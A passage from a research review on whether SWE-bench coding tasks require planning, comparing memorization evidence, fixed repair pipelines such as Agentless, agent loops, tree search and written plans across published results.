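To check whether the disguise simply makes code harder to read, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but with so few solved tasks, a small drop could easily go unnoticed.

The models kept most of their performance when the names were changed. DeepSeek-v4-Flash fell from 72.8% to 66.8%, so familiar names can explain only a modest part of its score. But a model may still recognise a bug and its repair under new names. Human experts revealed the issues to each model a little at a time, without showing it any code, and found signs of recall for more than 65% of tasks and recall of actual patch or test content for more than 18%.

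The clearest cases of memorization are tasks that nobody could solve by reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it said that improvements on the benchmark "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark at training time". It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken. Vals AI, which ran 88 models on Verified, now lists it as archived.

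### A two-line repair in Django

One of the Django tasks that OpenAI prints in full shows how few decisions a short repair can contain. The issue's title says that `ModelBackend.authenticate()` shouldn't make a database query when the username is `None`, which is Python's value for "nothing here". Before the fix, the method worked roughly like this:

1. If the caller gave no username, look for one under whatever name the project uses for logins, such as `email`.
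2. Ask the database for the user with that name.
3. Check the password.

If step 1 finds nothing, step 2 still queries the database for a user with no name. The reference patch adds two lines between the steps that stop the method if the username or password is missing.

An agent could reach the fix without much planning. The issue title includes the class and method names, so one search finds the file, `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. The method is short, and the only database query before the password check is easy to spot. The agent then has to make the method exit before that query runs.

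The only real choice is where to put the check. GPT-5.2 recalled this patch from memory, and OpenAI describes the recalled version as exact, but the model put the two correct lines before step 1. That would introduce a bug in projects where people log in by email. When code there passes the address as `email`, `username` is empty until step 1 fills it in, so the misplaced check would turn those users away.

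Avoiding or fixing the mistake takes very little lookahead. An agent can read the two lines above the query and see what they are for. It can also put the check in the wrong place, run a test that logs in by email, and move the check when the test fails.

### What a short patch can hide

This repair was easy to find because the issue shows where to look. Other short fixes take far more work. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the relevant code is often scattered across many files and that the issue may not make the root cause clear. A developer might spend a day tracing a wrong total on a web page back through a template, a cache and a database query, then fix it by changing one character. Researchers have also found issues with short reference patches that no agent they tried solved.

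Chen and colleagues describe another Django task, in which a method that Django generates automatically overwrites one that the user has written. The repair is to check whether the method already exists before adding the generated one. In the original repository, an agent searched for the familiar method name, found the right file almost at once, and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised repository, it took 217 actions and submitted the same patch, so the patch alone doesn't show how much work the agent did.

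A long search need not involve lookahead either. Chen and colleagues broke down two models' actions by type and found that more than 80% of the extra actions in their disguised runs were exploration (moving through folders, searching, reading files and trying out code). An agent can do all of this one step at a time, using each result to decide where to look next. It may instead plan the search, choosing an experiment that rules out several causes at once, but the patch would look the same.

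A small patch also doesn't guarantee that a task needs little lookahead. In the customer-records example, the choice of storage format could be a single line in a settings file, yet the problems caused by a wrong choice only appear five steps later.

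## Fixed pipelines that localize, repair and validate

To test whether tasks need planning, we can take the choice of the next step away from the model and count the tasks it can still solve. This is more direct than measuring patch size or search length, neither of which settles the question. Agentless (Xia et al., 2024) allows this test. It collects dozens of answers from a language model for each task, but a fixed program decides what to ask and when. The model can't request another search, run a command or return to an earlier stage.

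### One issue through Agentless

Xia and colleagues include a test for an issue in sqlfluff, a tool that checks database queries against style rules. Rule L060 flags the functions `IFNULL` and `NVL` and recommends `COALESCE` instead. The requested change is a warning that names the function actually found instead of using one wording for both. The example below uses the published system's steps and settings, but the model's answers before the test are invented.

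1. **Files.** The program prints the repository's folders and file names, and the model lists the files most likely to need editing. `L060.py` is an obvious candidate. The program also runs a text-similarity search between the issue and the code, leaving out folders that the model has marked as irrelevant. It merges the two lists and keeps three files.
2. **Classes and functions.** The model sees a skeleton of the three files, which has the headers of classes and functions but not their contents. It picks the class for rule L060 and the method that checks a query.
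3. **Lines.** The model reads the full code of those parts and names the places to edit. The program asks for this four times, with some randomness, and keeps the four answers separate.
4. **Repair.** For each of the four sets of locations, the program shows the model the code there, with ten lines of context on either side, and collects ten patches. That makes 40 candidates. One might insert the name of the function found, while another might always write `IFNULL` and so get `NVL` wrong.
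5. **Reproduction test.** The model writes 40 versions of a test for the reported problem. The program runs each on the unrepaired code, discards any that don't reproduce the problem, and keeps the most common of the rest. The sqlfluff test checks a query that uses both functions and expects two warnings, each naming one of them.
6. **Regression tests.** The program finds the existing tests that pass on the old code and asks the model which of them a correct fix might break, such as a test for the old wording. It runs the others on all 40 candidates and keeps the patches with the fewest failures.
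7. **Vote.** Of those, the program keeps the patches that pass the reproduction test, or ignores that test if none do. It then strips out comments and formatting and submits the version that occurs most often.

Agentless doesn't let the model choose the order of work or see how its patches performed in testing. If all 40 patches fail the reproduction test, the model doesn't receive the error messages and can't revise the patches. An agent can use the error message from a failing test to choose its next edit.

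### The 2024 scores

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite (32.0%), the best result of any open-source system at the time, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent, an agent loop from the Princeton group behind SWE-bench, solved 18.3% with the same model at $2.53 per task. On SWE-bench Verified, also with GPT-4o, Agentless solved 38.8% and SWE-agent 23.2%.

Several commercial systems did better than Agentless on Lite, the best scoring 43.0%. MentatBot, which used GPT-4o as Agentless did, scored 38.0%. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), a study of how the submitted systems work, classifies MentatBot as a human-designed workflow that gives the model some freedom within and between stages. Its lead over Agentless is therefore weak evidence that a model should choose the whole order of work itself.

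Xia and colleagues argue that the agents of the time failed tasks because they had too much freedom. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, often misused its tools, and tended to build on an early mistake instead of noticing it. These reasons for restricting a weak agent apply less to a model that uses tools well and corrects itself.

### Where the pipeline loses tasks

Agentless writes more correct patches than it submits, as its results on Lite under different selection rules show:

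| How the program picks among the 40 patches | Tasks solved, of 300 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 77 |
| Existing tests, then vote | 81 |
| Existing tests, reproduction test, then vote | 96 |
| Always the best candidate | 126 |

The last row is an upper bound, since nobody could know which candidate was best without the hidden tests. In at least 30 tasks, the model had written a passing patch but the program submitted a different one. For those tasks, the program needed a better test of what the issue required, rather than more foresight while writing the patches.

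The model wrote a test that reproduced the problem for 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed once the developers' own fix was applied. Xia and colleagues attribute this partly to issues that lack the details needed for a complete test. Even so, the reproduction tests added 15 solved tasks, more than any other part of the selection.

The other losses come earlier. The shortlist still contained the location of the reference patch in 81.7% of tasks after the file stage and in 58.3% after the class and function stage. Each of the four line-level sets contained it in about 49% of tasks, and the four together in 56.3%. A missed location does not always mean a failed task, because some tasks have a valid fix elsewhere. But it usually makes a fix less likely, because the later prompts contain only what the earlier stages kept. If the shortlist omits the right file, all 40 patches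 start from the wrong code.

### Who does the planning

Agentless follows an order of work chosen by its programmers, who decided that narrowing the search from files to functions to lines would make each question small enough for the model to answer, and that testing should follow repair. The stages resemble Korf's serializable subgoals. Agentless uses the same stages for hundreds of different issues, so they can't contain a plan for any particular repair.

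The choice of location still has delayed consequences, like the choice of storage format in the customer-records example. A bad location may look fine until every patch built on it fails, and Agentless never goes back to choose another during a run. An agent could reduce this risk by looking ahead, for instance by imagining the edit it would make in each candidate location before choosing one. Agentless instead tries several locations and compares the resulting patches.

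Xia and colleagues found that Agentless solved 88 tasks with 40 patches from a single set of locations, and 96 with the same number of patches divided among four sets. Merging the four sets into one long prompt gave only 85, although the merged prompt contained the right location more often than any single set. So the gain came from keeping the sets separate and testing the patches from each. A few patches give most of the benefit, since one from each of the four sets was enough to solve 80 tasks.

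But the four samples all come from the same shortlist of files, so none of them can solve a task if the first stage missed the file that needs changing. This may help explain the pipeline's main weakness. Agentless did about as well as the leading commercial agents when the issue gave some clue to the location, but worse when it gave none. Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' code-search tools. An agent that finds nothing under one name can try another, then follow a function call into a file that nothing in the issue pointed to. This kind of search takes persistence and feedback, but not necessarily lookahead.

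### The same model in a pipeline and in a loop

Later models have also been tested with both fixed pipelines and agents. Brand and Denain compare two scores for DeepSeek R1-0528, a 2025 reasoning model, which reached 57.6% on Verified with Agentless, according to its developer, and 33% in Epoch AI's agent loop. They also cite a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o with Agentless, which is lower than the figure from Xia and colleagues but higher than the model's 23% with SWE-agent.

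The most informative case is Kimi-Dev, a 72-billion-parameter model that Moonshot AI trained for pipeline work and then adapted into an agent. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the model's scores on Verified in a pipeline and as an agent, along with results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pipeline, 40 candidate patches | Agent loop, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 23.2% |
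| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 57.6% | 33% |
| Kimi-Dev | 60.4% | 48.6% |

The pipeline leads in every row, but the comparison is uneven because the pipeline chooses from 40 patches and the agent makes one attempt. Tool use also complicates the R1 comparison. Brand and Denain found that some models in Epoch's set-up often failed to call the tools, which ended the attempt. A model that can't format a tool call may score badly in a loop however well it plans, so the 25-point gap probably reflects tool use as much as the tasks.

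Kimi-Dev allows a fairer comparison. Its pipeline is simpler than that of Agentless, with no separate stages for finding functions and lines. In one role, the model picks files, reads them whole and writes a patch. In the other, it picks test files and writes a test that should fail before the repair and pass after it. With a single patch and a single test, this pipeline scored 48.0%, almost the same as the agent version's 48.6%. But the agent version was also trained on 5,016 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two differ in training as well as in whether the model chooses the next step.

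The pipeline's other 12 points came from generating more patches and tests. The program runs every test j with and without every patch i, and gives each patch the score

S(i) = Σ FP(i, j) / Σ F(j) + Σ PP(i, j) / Σ P(j),

where the sums run over the tests. F(j) and P(j) count the checks in test j that fail and pass on the old code. FP(i, j) counts the failing checks that patch i repairs, and PP(i, j) the passing ones that it preserves. A patch that repairs everything and breaks nothing scores 2. With just three patches and three tests, this rule already beat a majority vote over 40 patches. As in Agentless, the program gains a lot from checking results after the fact.

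The agent does better when both versions get many attempts. Within ten attempts, it produced at least one passing patch for 74.0% of the tasks, while the pipeline needed thirty to reach 73.8%. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that the agent has more potential. Since the two score about the same on one attempt, the agent's attempts probably differ more from one another and so solve more tasks in total.

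They also looked at when the agent's successes happen. They ran it three times on each of the 500 tasks, for 1,500 runs, and used another model to mark the point where it had first finished a repair but not yet tested it. Submitting at that point would have solved the task in 605 runs. Letting the agent continue to test, reconsider and redo its work added 113. The first complete repair was therefore enough in about five in six of the successful runs. In the rest, the agent could both write tests and revise its patch after that point, so the count doesn't show how much each contributed.

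### Leaderboard gaps

Agents do far better against fixed pipelines on public leaderboards than in these comparisons. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* grouped the entries up to July 2025 by what controls the order of work. On Verified, the 14 fixed pipelines with no agent had a median score of 24.7% and a best of 50.8%, compared with 54.2% and 73.2% for the 31 entries in which a single agent chose its own steps.

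Most of that difference could come from the models. The pipeline group includes the benchmark's original baselines, which retrieve some files and prompt a model for a patch. Their best score on Verified was 7%, with Claude 3 Opus. The best single-agent entry used Claude 4 Opus, a much later model. The highest score on the leaderboard at the time, 75.2%, came from an entry in neither group. It ran agents inside a fixed series of stages, so a human-written order of work did not prevent a system from ranking first.

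The best score on Verified was 76.8% by September 2025, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026), and 80.9% by February 2026. The later score is about 20 points above Kimi-Dev's 60.4%, but Kimi-Dev is a mid-sized open model from 2025, and the later score belongs to one of the best commercial models of 2026. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the agent loop would require running the newer model through a pipeline, which recent evaluations tend not to do. All eight configurations in *SWE-bench Science* (2026) are agents, such as GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, and *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) also used only agent frameworks.

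*Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) reports that scores on Verified rose from 33% for GPT-4o at the launch in August 2024 to over 70% for the leading agents by mid-2025. The 33% appears to be the Agentless result that Brand and Denain quote. The rise therefore reflects both better models and a change from a pipeline to agents, and these figures don't separate the two effects.

### Other languages, new features and several files

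Verified consists mostly of short Python repairs, the kind of task Agentless was designed for. Harder and less familiar tasks are a better test of whether a fixed order of work is enough. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), from ByteDance, has 1,632 tasks in Java, TypeScript, JavaScript, Go, Rust, C and C++. It tests nine models in adapted versions of Agentless, SWE-agent and OpenHands (an open-source platform for coding agents), and lists Python results beside those for the new languages. The table shows five of the models, and its right-hand columns pool the seven new languages, weighted by number of tasks.

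| Model | Python: pipeline | Python: SWE-agent | Python: OpenHands | Other: pipeline | Other: SWE-agent | Other: OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 18.8% | 25.6% | 3.8% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 48.2% | 28.8% | 16.0% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.2% | 2.0% | 26.0% | 5.9% | 3.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4% | 24.8% | 39.0% | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 45.8% | 52.2% | 4.8% | 8.4% | 9.3% |

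On Python, the pipeline beat both agents with eight of the nine models, all except Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Multi-SWE-bench* concludes that agents adapt better to other languages, and OpenHands has the highest single score in most of them. But when results are pooled across the languages other than Python, the pipeline still came first with GPT-4o, o1 and R1, while both Claude models did clearly better as agents. Which approach does better therefore depends on the model at least as much as on the tasks. R1 solved 2.0% of the Python tasks with SWE-agent and 42.2% of the same tasks in the pipeline, so the difficulty of the repairs can hardly explain the lower score.

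Every method did badly outside Python. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pipeline solved 78 of the 1,632 tasks, SWE-agent solved 137 and OpenHands solved 151. That model used both the pipeline and the agent scaffolds competently, so its results are the best ones for finding tasks where it helps to let the model choose its own steps. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seven languages other than Python | Pipeline | SWE-agent | OpenHands |
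|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes solved | about 60 | 106 | 114 |
| New features solved | 10 | 21 | 29 |
| Improvements to existing features solved | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Tasks over an hour for a human solved, of 608 | 5 | 17 | 19 |

The agents' advantage was larger on new features than on bug fixes, and largest on tasks that human reviewers expected to take more than an hour. This would make sense if bigger tasks need a more flexible order of work. But the numbers are small, and the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pipeline and OpenHands each solved 5 of the 45 Python tasks in the over-an-hour group. With o1, the pipeline solved 10 of the 608 longer tasks in the other languages, while SWE-agent solved 12 and OpenHands solved 5.

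The pipeline was the best of the three methods on single-file repairs in five of the seven languages, but all three succeeded less often as the number of files to change grew. The pipeline located those files more accurately than OpenHands but more often failed to write a working patch after finding them. Unlike the pipeline, OpenHands could run its edit and react to the result.

Some of the pipeline's failures had little to do with planning. Its first prompt lists the whole repository, and for some TypeScript projects the list was too long for the model to read. One project with 27,632 files supplies 174 of the 224 TypeScript tasks. In JavaScript, the tool that extracts functions missed some common ways of writing them. The developers also removed the patch-selection stage because running tests across so many languages was cumbersome. In the original Agentless, the tests in that stage had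 raised the number of solved tasks from 77 to 96. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), a benchmark built from newer issues, also ran Agentless without selection, generating only one patch per task. Low scores for "Agentless" on such suites therefore come from a weaker system than the one that did well in 2024.

The agents were handicapped too, and often used up their 50-turn limit without submitting anything. Simple pipelines also remained competitive on at least one harder benchmark. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) chose Agentless Lite as one of the strongest open-source baselines on SWE-bench Multimodal, which covers visual and user-facing software. Agentless Lite retrieves five files by text similarity and asks the model for a repair until it gets a valid patch.

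### What a pipeline's success implies

A fixed pipeline sets the sequence of actions in advance, so the tasks it solves do not require the model to choose one. Kimi-Dev solved 60.4% of Verified, or 302 tasks, this way. At least one of thirty attempts passed on 73.8% of tasks, but a single success in thirty is not a reliable solution, and only the hidden tests could identify it. Some of the successes may come from memory. Yang and colleagues removed the benchmark's repositories from the data they collected, but the Qwen model they started from may already have seen them.

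The result is weaker evidence about lookahead in general, because a model can think ahead inside a single answer. It might consider three possible repairs, work out which existing callers each would break, and write only the third. This would count as one step in the pipeline. Kimi-Dev very likely does something similar. Its reinforcement learning rewarded only patches that passed the tests. During that training, its answers grew longer as its success rate rose, and they contained detailed analysis and reconsideration of its own work.

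GPT-4o's results are better evidence that many tasks need little explicit planning. It isn't a reasoning model, and in the Multi-SWE-bench runs it wrote only about 4,200 tokens per Python issue across the pipeline, including patches. That is enough to write out some planning, but not to compare many long sequences of edits. GPT-4o still solved over a third of the Python tasks. It may have relied on good judgement learned in training instead.

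Failures are much harder to interpret. On 174 of the 300 Lite tasks, none of GPT-4o's 40 patches was correct. Some of those tasks lack information that the hidden tests require. In others, the program may have discarded the right file early, or the model may have needed to see one failed test to correct a small mistake. Some may have required planning several edits ahead, but the score doesn't separate them from the rest.

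Better models have since solved many more tasks while following the same fixed steps. On Verified, Agentless rose from 38.8% with GPT-4o to 57.6% with DeepSeek R1-0528, so a large share of GPT-4o's failures came from the quality of its individual answers, not from the fixed order of work. The tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only as an agent are more likely to need a flexible order, but an agent also sees the results of its edits. Researchers have to vary feedback and planning separately to tell whether it succeeded by planning ahead or by reacting to those results.

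## Removing interaction and adding explicit planning

One way to tell planning from reacting is to take away an agent's chance to react. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) did this by putting most of a repository into a single prompt and asking for the repair. Other researchers kept the agent loop and added a search procedure or a written plan.

### The whole repository in one prompt

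Most coding agents see a repository a piece at a time, as a robot must see an unfamiliar building. Jiang and colleagues point out that a SWE-bench agent doesn't have to work this way, because it has the complete source code from the start, making the environment what they call "fully observable". A model that could read all the code at once would not need to explore it.

Gemini 1.5 Pro can read 2 million tokens, but only 21.2% of the Verified tasks fit within that limit. Removing comments, documentation, tests and files in other languages raised the share to 85.0%. Jiang and colleagues also had the model rank the files by relevance, using only the issue and the folder structure, and added them to the prompt in that order until it was full. For 98.8% of the tasks, this kept the files that needed changing.

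The paper tests two ways of getting a patch. In DirectSolve, the model reads the prompt, copies out the relevant code, reasons step by step and writes the patch, all in one answer. In SelectSolve, the long-context model only picks six files, and a second model reads those and writes the patch. The second model could therefore be Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was better at coding than the long-context model but couldn't read nearly as much text.

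Both methods still collected eight patches per task, and a program chose among them using tests and a vote, as in Agentless. The agent in the comparison, CodeAct from OpenHands, made one attempt per task. All scores are on Verified.

| Model that writes the patch | Agentless, 8 patches | CodeAct agent, one attempt | Repository in the prompt, 8 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32.0% | 18.8% | 38.0% (DirectSolve) |
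| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8% | 46.4% | 50.8% (DirectSolve) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.2% | 58.0% | 48.6% (SelectSolve, with Gemini 1.5 Pro picking the files) |

The 19-point lead over the agent with Gemini 1.5 Pro probably has more to do with the agent's prompts than with exploration. Agentless scored only 11.0% with that model until Jiang and colleagues adapted it, and they ran CodeAct without a similar adaptation. The Gemini 2.5 Pro comparison is more informative, and the extra patches don't seem to explain its result, since the model scored 51% on a random 100 tasks without test-based selection.

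With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent solved 47 more tasks than SelectSolve, even though the agent had only one attempt. It could open a seventh file, or run its patch and read the error. Either would help without any lookahead, so the gap doesn't show that the agent planned better.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 254 tasks with DirectSolve. It gave a single answer to each, so it didn't have to plan a sequence of actions. It may have remembered some of the fixes. As in a pipeline, it could still think ahead within its answer, and reasoning of some kind mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 32% to 9% on a sample of 100 tasks. The share of tasks for which at least one of eight patches was correct also fell, from 50% to 16%, so the model didn't just become less consistent.

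DirectSolve also cost more, at about $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless. Exploration can therefore be worthwhile even when a task doesn't require it, because it lets the agent read less.

### Tree search over an agent's steps

If agents fail because they commit to bad steps too early, a search over alternative steps should help. Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Search*, tested this with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree of possible continuations and spends most of its effort on branches that look promising or that it has rarely tried. For a coding agent, each node is a state of the repository plus what the agent has read, and each branch is an action such as a search or an edit. SWE-Search repeats the following steps:

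1. It picks a node to continue from.
2. The agent takes an action there. SWE-Search saves each version of the code, so it can return to any earlier one.
3. A language model reads the history so far, scores the new state and explains the score in writing.
4. If the search later returns to the parent node, the agent sees that explanation before it tries something else.

The rule for picking a node gives each action *a* in state *s* the value

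UCT(s, a) = V(s, a) + C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + α e^(−β(d − 1)) − γ √d,

where V is the model's score, N counts visits, d is the depth in the tree, and the other letters are constants. The second term favours neglected branches. The last two favour branching near the start and discourage going deeper. At the end, several copies of the model debate up to five finished patches, and a judge picks one.

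SWE-Search carries out an action and goes back if the result looks bad, whereas a planner would predict the result first. In one sympy task, the gain came from the evaluator's feedback and a second attempt. The agent stopped too soon after its tests passed, and the evaluator gave the state a low score because the tests missed some cases. The search then returned to an earlier state, where the agent wrote new tests, saw them fail, and fixed the code.

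On SWE-bench Lite, the search raised GPT-4o's score from 25.7% to 31.0%, or 16 more tasks out of 300. Four other models gained between 4.0 and 6.7 points. Antoniades and colleagues report an average relative gain of 23%, but they appear to have divided by the score with search. Dividing by the score without search gives about 30%.

The search behind that gain could run for up to 100 iterations per issue, and *DARS* (Aggarwal, Kamal and colleagues, 2025) puts its cost at 14 times that of a single run. The comparison above is with one run of the base agent. Fourteen independent runs, with a reasonable way to pick among the patches, might have done as well or better.

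### Search against plain resampling

Aggarwal and colleagues compare how many tasks different systems solve with at least one of their candidate patches. With GPT-4o and five candidates, SWE-Search, which uses tree search, solved 34.0% of Lite, up about 8 points from 25.7% for a single run. MASAI, which samples its patches independently, rose 12 points, from 23% to 35%. The two systems start from different agents, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that tree search helped more than independent sampling.

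DARS, the system built by Aggarwal and colleagues, finishes a whole attempt, then returns to a few important points, such as an edit or the final submission, and tries an alternative after showing the model what happened last time. With GPT-4o, it raised the score on Lite from 21.7% to 37.0%, while the cost per issue rose from $0.80 to $7.92. Aggarwal and colleagues also varied how many steps of the earlier attempt the model gets to read, which they call "lookahead", so the experiment measures the value of hindsight. The system solved 5 of 20 issues with five steps, 8 with ten steps and 10 with the complete record. It still solved 8 when the model saw only the earlier action at the branching point and none of what followed.

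Comparisons with matched budgets exist for other kinds of task. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) found that independent attempts beat an agent on 216 competitive programming problems, both at equal cost and at an equal number of model calls. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) compares methods for generating research ideas. A single draft scored 5.31, a structured loop scored 5.55, and the best of three independent drafts scored 6.10 with about as many calls as the loop. The same automatic critic both picked the best draft and graded it, which favours resampling.

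Tree search does better in some settings. *Agent Alpha* (2026) reports that a step-level search clearly outperformed the leading methods on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. The search can keep the good early steps of a failed attempt, while independent sampling starts over each time.

For repository repair, the closest comparison comes from *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, whose method scores several candidate actions with a learned estimator and executes the best. These are its results on 50 Verified tasks:

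| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Base agent | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Best action at each step | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Best of five complete runs | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Both | 40.0% | 40.0% |

An estimator trained on 80,000 recorded runs judged the agent's candidate actions at each step. With Qwen, choosing actions this way worked as well as choosing among five complete runs. It should also take less compute, because the agent reads its long history only once per step and writes just a few extra candidates. With GPT-4o, choosing among complete runs worked better.

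### Written plans and who writes them

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested written plans directly, whereas tree search never produces a plan that anyone can read. DCAS is software that sits between a coding tool and its model, which allowed them to run other companies' models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The same small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, carried out every repair, and only the source of the plan changed. The planner could read the repository but not edit it, and wrote a plan of at most eight steps. The small model then had up to 100 turns to follow the plan.

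| Source of the plan | Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% to 56.0%, depending on settings |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

Adding a plan from Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 15 points, or 75 tasks, much more than SWE-Search gained. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute this entirely to the quality of the plan. That explanation is fair but incomplete, because a repair plan contains more than an order of work, and a stronger model's plan can work as a very good hint. If the plan for the Django login bug says to open `backends.py` and return early when the username is missing, it already contains the file's location, the diagnosis and the fix, so the small model only has to write the code.

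The small model's own plans are a better test, because no stronger model supplies the answer. They added 5.4 points, but some of that gain may come from extra reading, since the planning phase allowed up to 500 turns for reading code that the agent without a plan didn't get. A fairer control would allow the same amount of reading without asking for a plan. The gain was smaller in two other scaffolds, at 1.4 points (seven tasks) in OpenCode and 1.8 points (nine tasks) in mini-swe-agent.

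Thangarajah and colleagues then tried to train planning into the model by recording another model solving 576 issues and fine-tuning Qwen3-Coder-30B on the planning phases alone. Its score rose from 42.8% to 53.8% without writing a plan, and asking it for one no longer helped (53.2%). They conclude that it had absorbed the planning habits that suit Claude Code. But the training data contains 14,162 turns, about 25 per issue. Each issue needs only one plan, so most of those turns must be searching and reading, and the model may mainly have learned to explore a repository well.

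Such gains may not carry over to other work either. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested models that others had trained on SWE-bench-style runs. The models improved little or not at all on other programming tasks, even within Django. A general planning skill should have helped with at least some of those tasks.

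### Why search might add so little

A small gain from search has at least three possible explanations. The tasks may need little lookahead. The model may already look ahead in its own reasoning, so external search repeats that work. Or the search may score the states it visits inaccurately and follow the wrong branches.

There is good evidence that tree search can do worse than simpler methods when its evaluator is inaccurate. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) built artificial evaluators of known accuracy by taking correct scores and reversing some of them at random. On database queries and school mathematics, tree search did worse than picking the best of several complete answers when the evaluator was at most 80% accurate. It did better at around 90%, but was at least 10 to 20 times slower. SWE-Search's evaluator picked a correct patch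 73% of the time when there was one, and the debate raised this to 84%. These figures measure something slightly different from the accuracy in Chen and White's experiments, but they don't suggest an evaluator good enough for deep search.

Even so, SWE-Search lost little by choosing the wrong final patch. With GPT-4o, a perfect choice among its finished patches would have raised the score only from 31.0% to 34.0%. Any serious misjudgement must have come earlier, when it chose which branches to extend. An early version of the evaluator gave low scores to agents that had just found the right file. Without written feedback, the agent also often repeated almost the same action when the search returned to an earlier state. Better scoring alone can't fix this, because the search then has few real alternatives to choose between.

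The case for internal lookahead is that models do worse when they can't reason. In addition to the DirectSolve result, *SWE-AGILE* (Lian, Liu et al., 2026) found that an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B solved 15.8% of Verified when it reasoned before each action and almost none without reasoning. (The paper prints 0.03%, which is impossible because one success in two runs of 500 tasks is 0.1%. The correct figure may be 3%.) The agent also took 44 steps on average without reasoning, up from 16.

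But a model uses reasoning for much more than looking ahead, such as understanding the code and working out what an error message means. Lian and colleagues found that the agent did better when it discarded its reasoning after each step (15.8%) than when it kept all of it (12.4%). If the agent had depended on a long plan made early on, discarding that plan should have hurt its performance. However, small models also handle very long prompts badly, which may have hidden a benefit of keeping the reasoning.

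Two experiments would help separate the explanations. One would give tree search and independent sampling the same budget and accurate test results for every finished patch. The other would let the model reason about the current code and errors, but not about later steps, and then add a search that uses the same accurate test results.

| Why search adds little | Equal budgets, accurate test results | No reasoning about later steps | The same restricted model with search |
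|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs little lookahead | Search and sampling about level | Score holds up | Little change |
| The model already looks ahead | Search and sampling about level | Score falls | Score recovers |
| The search misjudges states | Search pulls ahead | Could go either way | Score improves if lookahead was missing |

The accurate results should cover only finished patches. If an evaluator scored every intermediate step perfectly, greedy choice would be enough on any task, and the experiment wouldn't measure lookahead. Restricting reasoning is harder, because a model can't easily judge an edit without considering what the edit will do. Researchers could approximate this restriction by training a model to write only about the current state, then using puzzles of known depth to check that it had stopped looking ahead.

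## What recorded agent runs show about difficulty and strategy

Recorded runs give researchers less control than those experiments would, but many thousands already exist. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, produced by 19 agents built from 14 models and eight scaffolds. Nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks, so researchers can compare different agents on the same task and the same agent on different tasks. Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by every agent, 55 by none, and 416 by some.

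### Twelve short patches that no agent found

For 12 of the 55 unsolved tasks, the reference patch changes at most ten lines in a single file. OpenAI's reviewers expected four of these repairs to take under 15 minutes and the other eight under an hour.

Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the 12 unsolved tasks with 25 equally simple tasks that every agent solved. The patches were about the same length, averaging 4.75 changed lines for the unsolved tasks and 3.76 for the solved ones. Of the 90 features they tested, five differed at the usual 5% significance level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The clearest difference was in the number of fail-to-pass tests, which averaged 2.42 for the unsolved tasks and 1.24 for the solved ones. The issue included code for reproducing the bug in about two-thirds of the unsolved tasks and only a quarter of the solved ones, so a lack of such code doesn't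 explain the failures.

The trajectories show that in all 12 tasks the best agent found the file that the developers had changed, and in ten it edited that file. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the failures to poor architectural judgement. Typically, the agent repaired the code where the fault showed up instead of the code that caused it, for example by patching a function's caller when the function itself was wrong. In the other two tasks, one agent abandoned a correct fix partway through, and another used the wrong commands for the typesetting language TeX.

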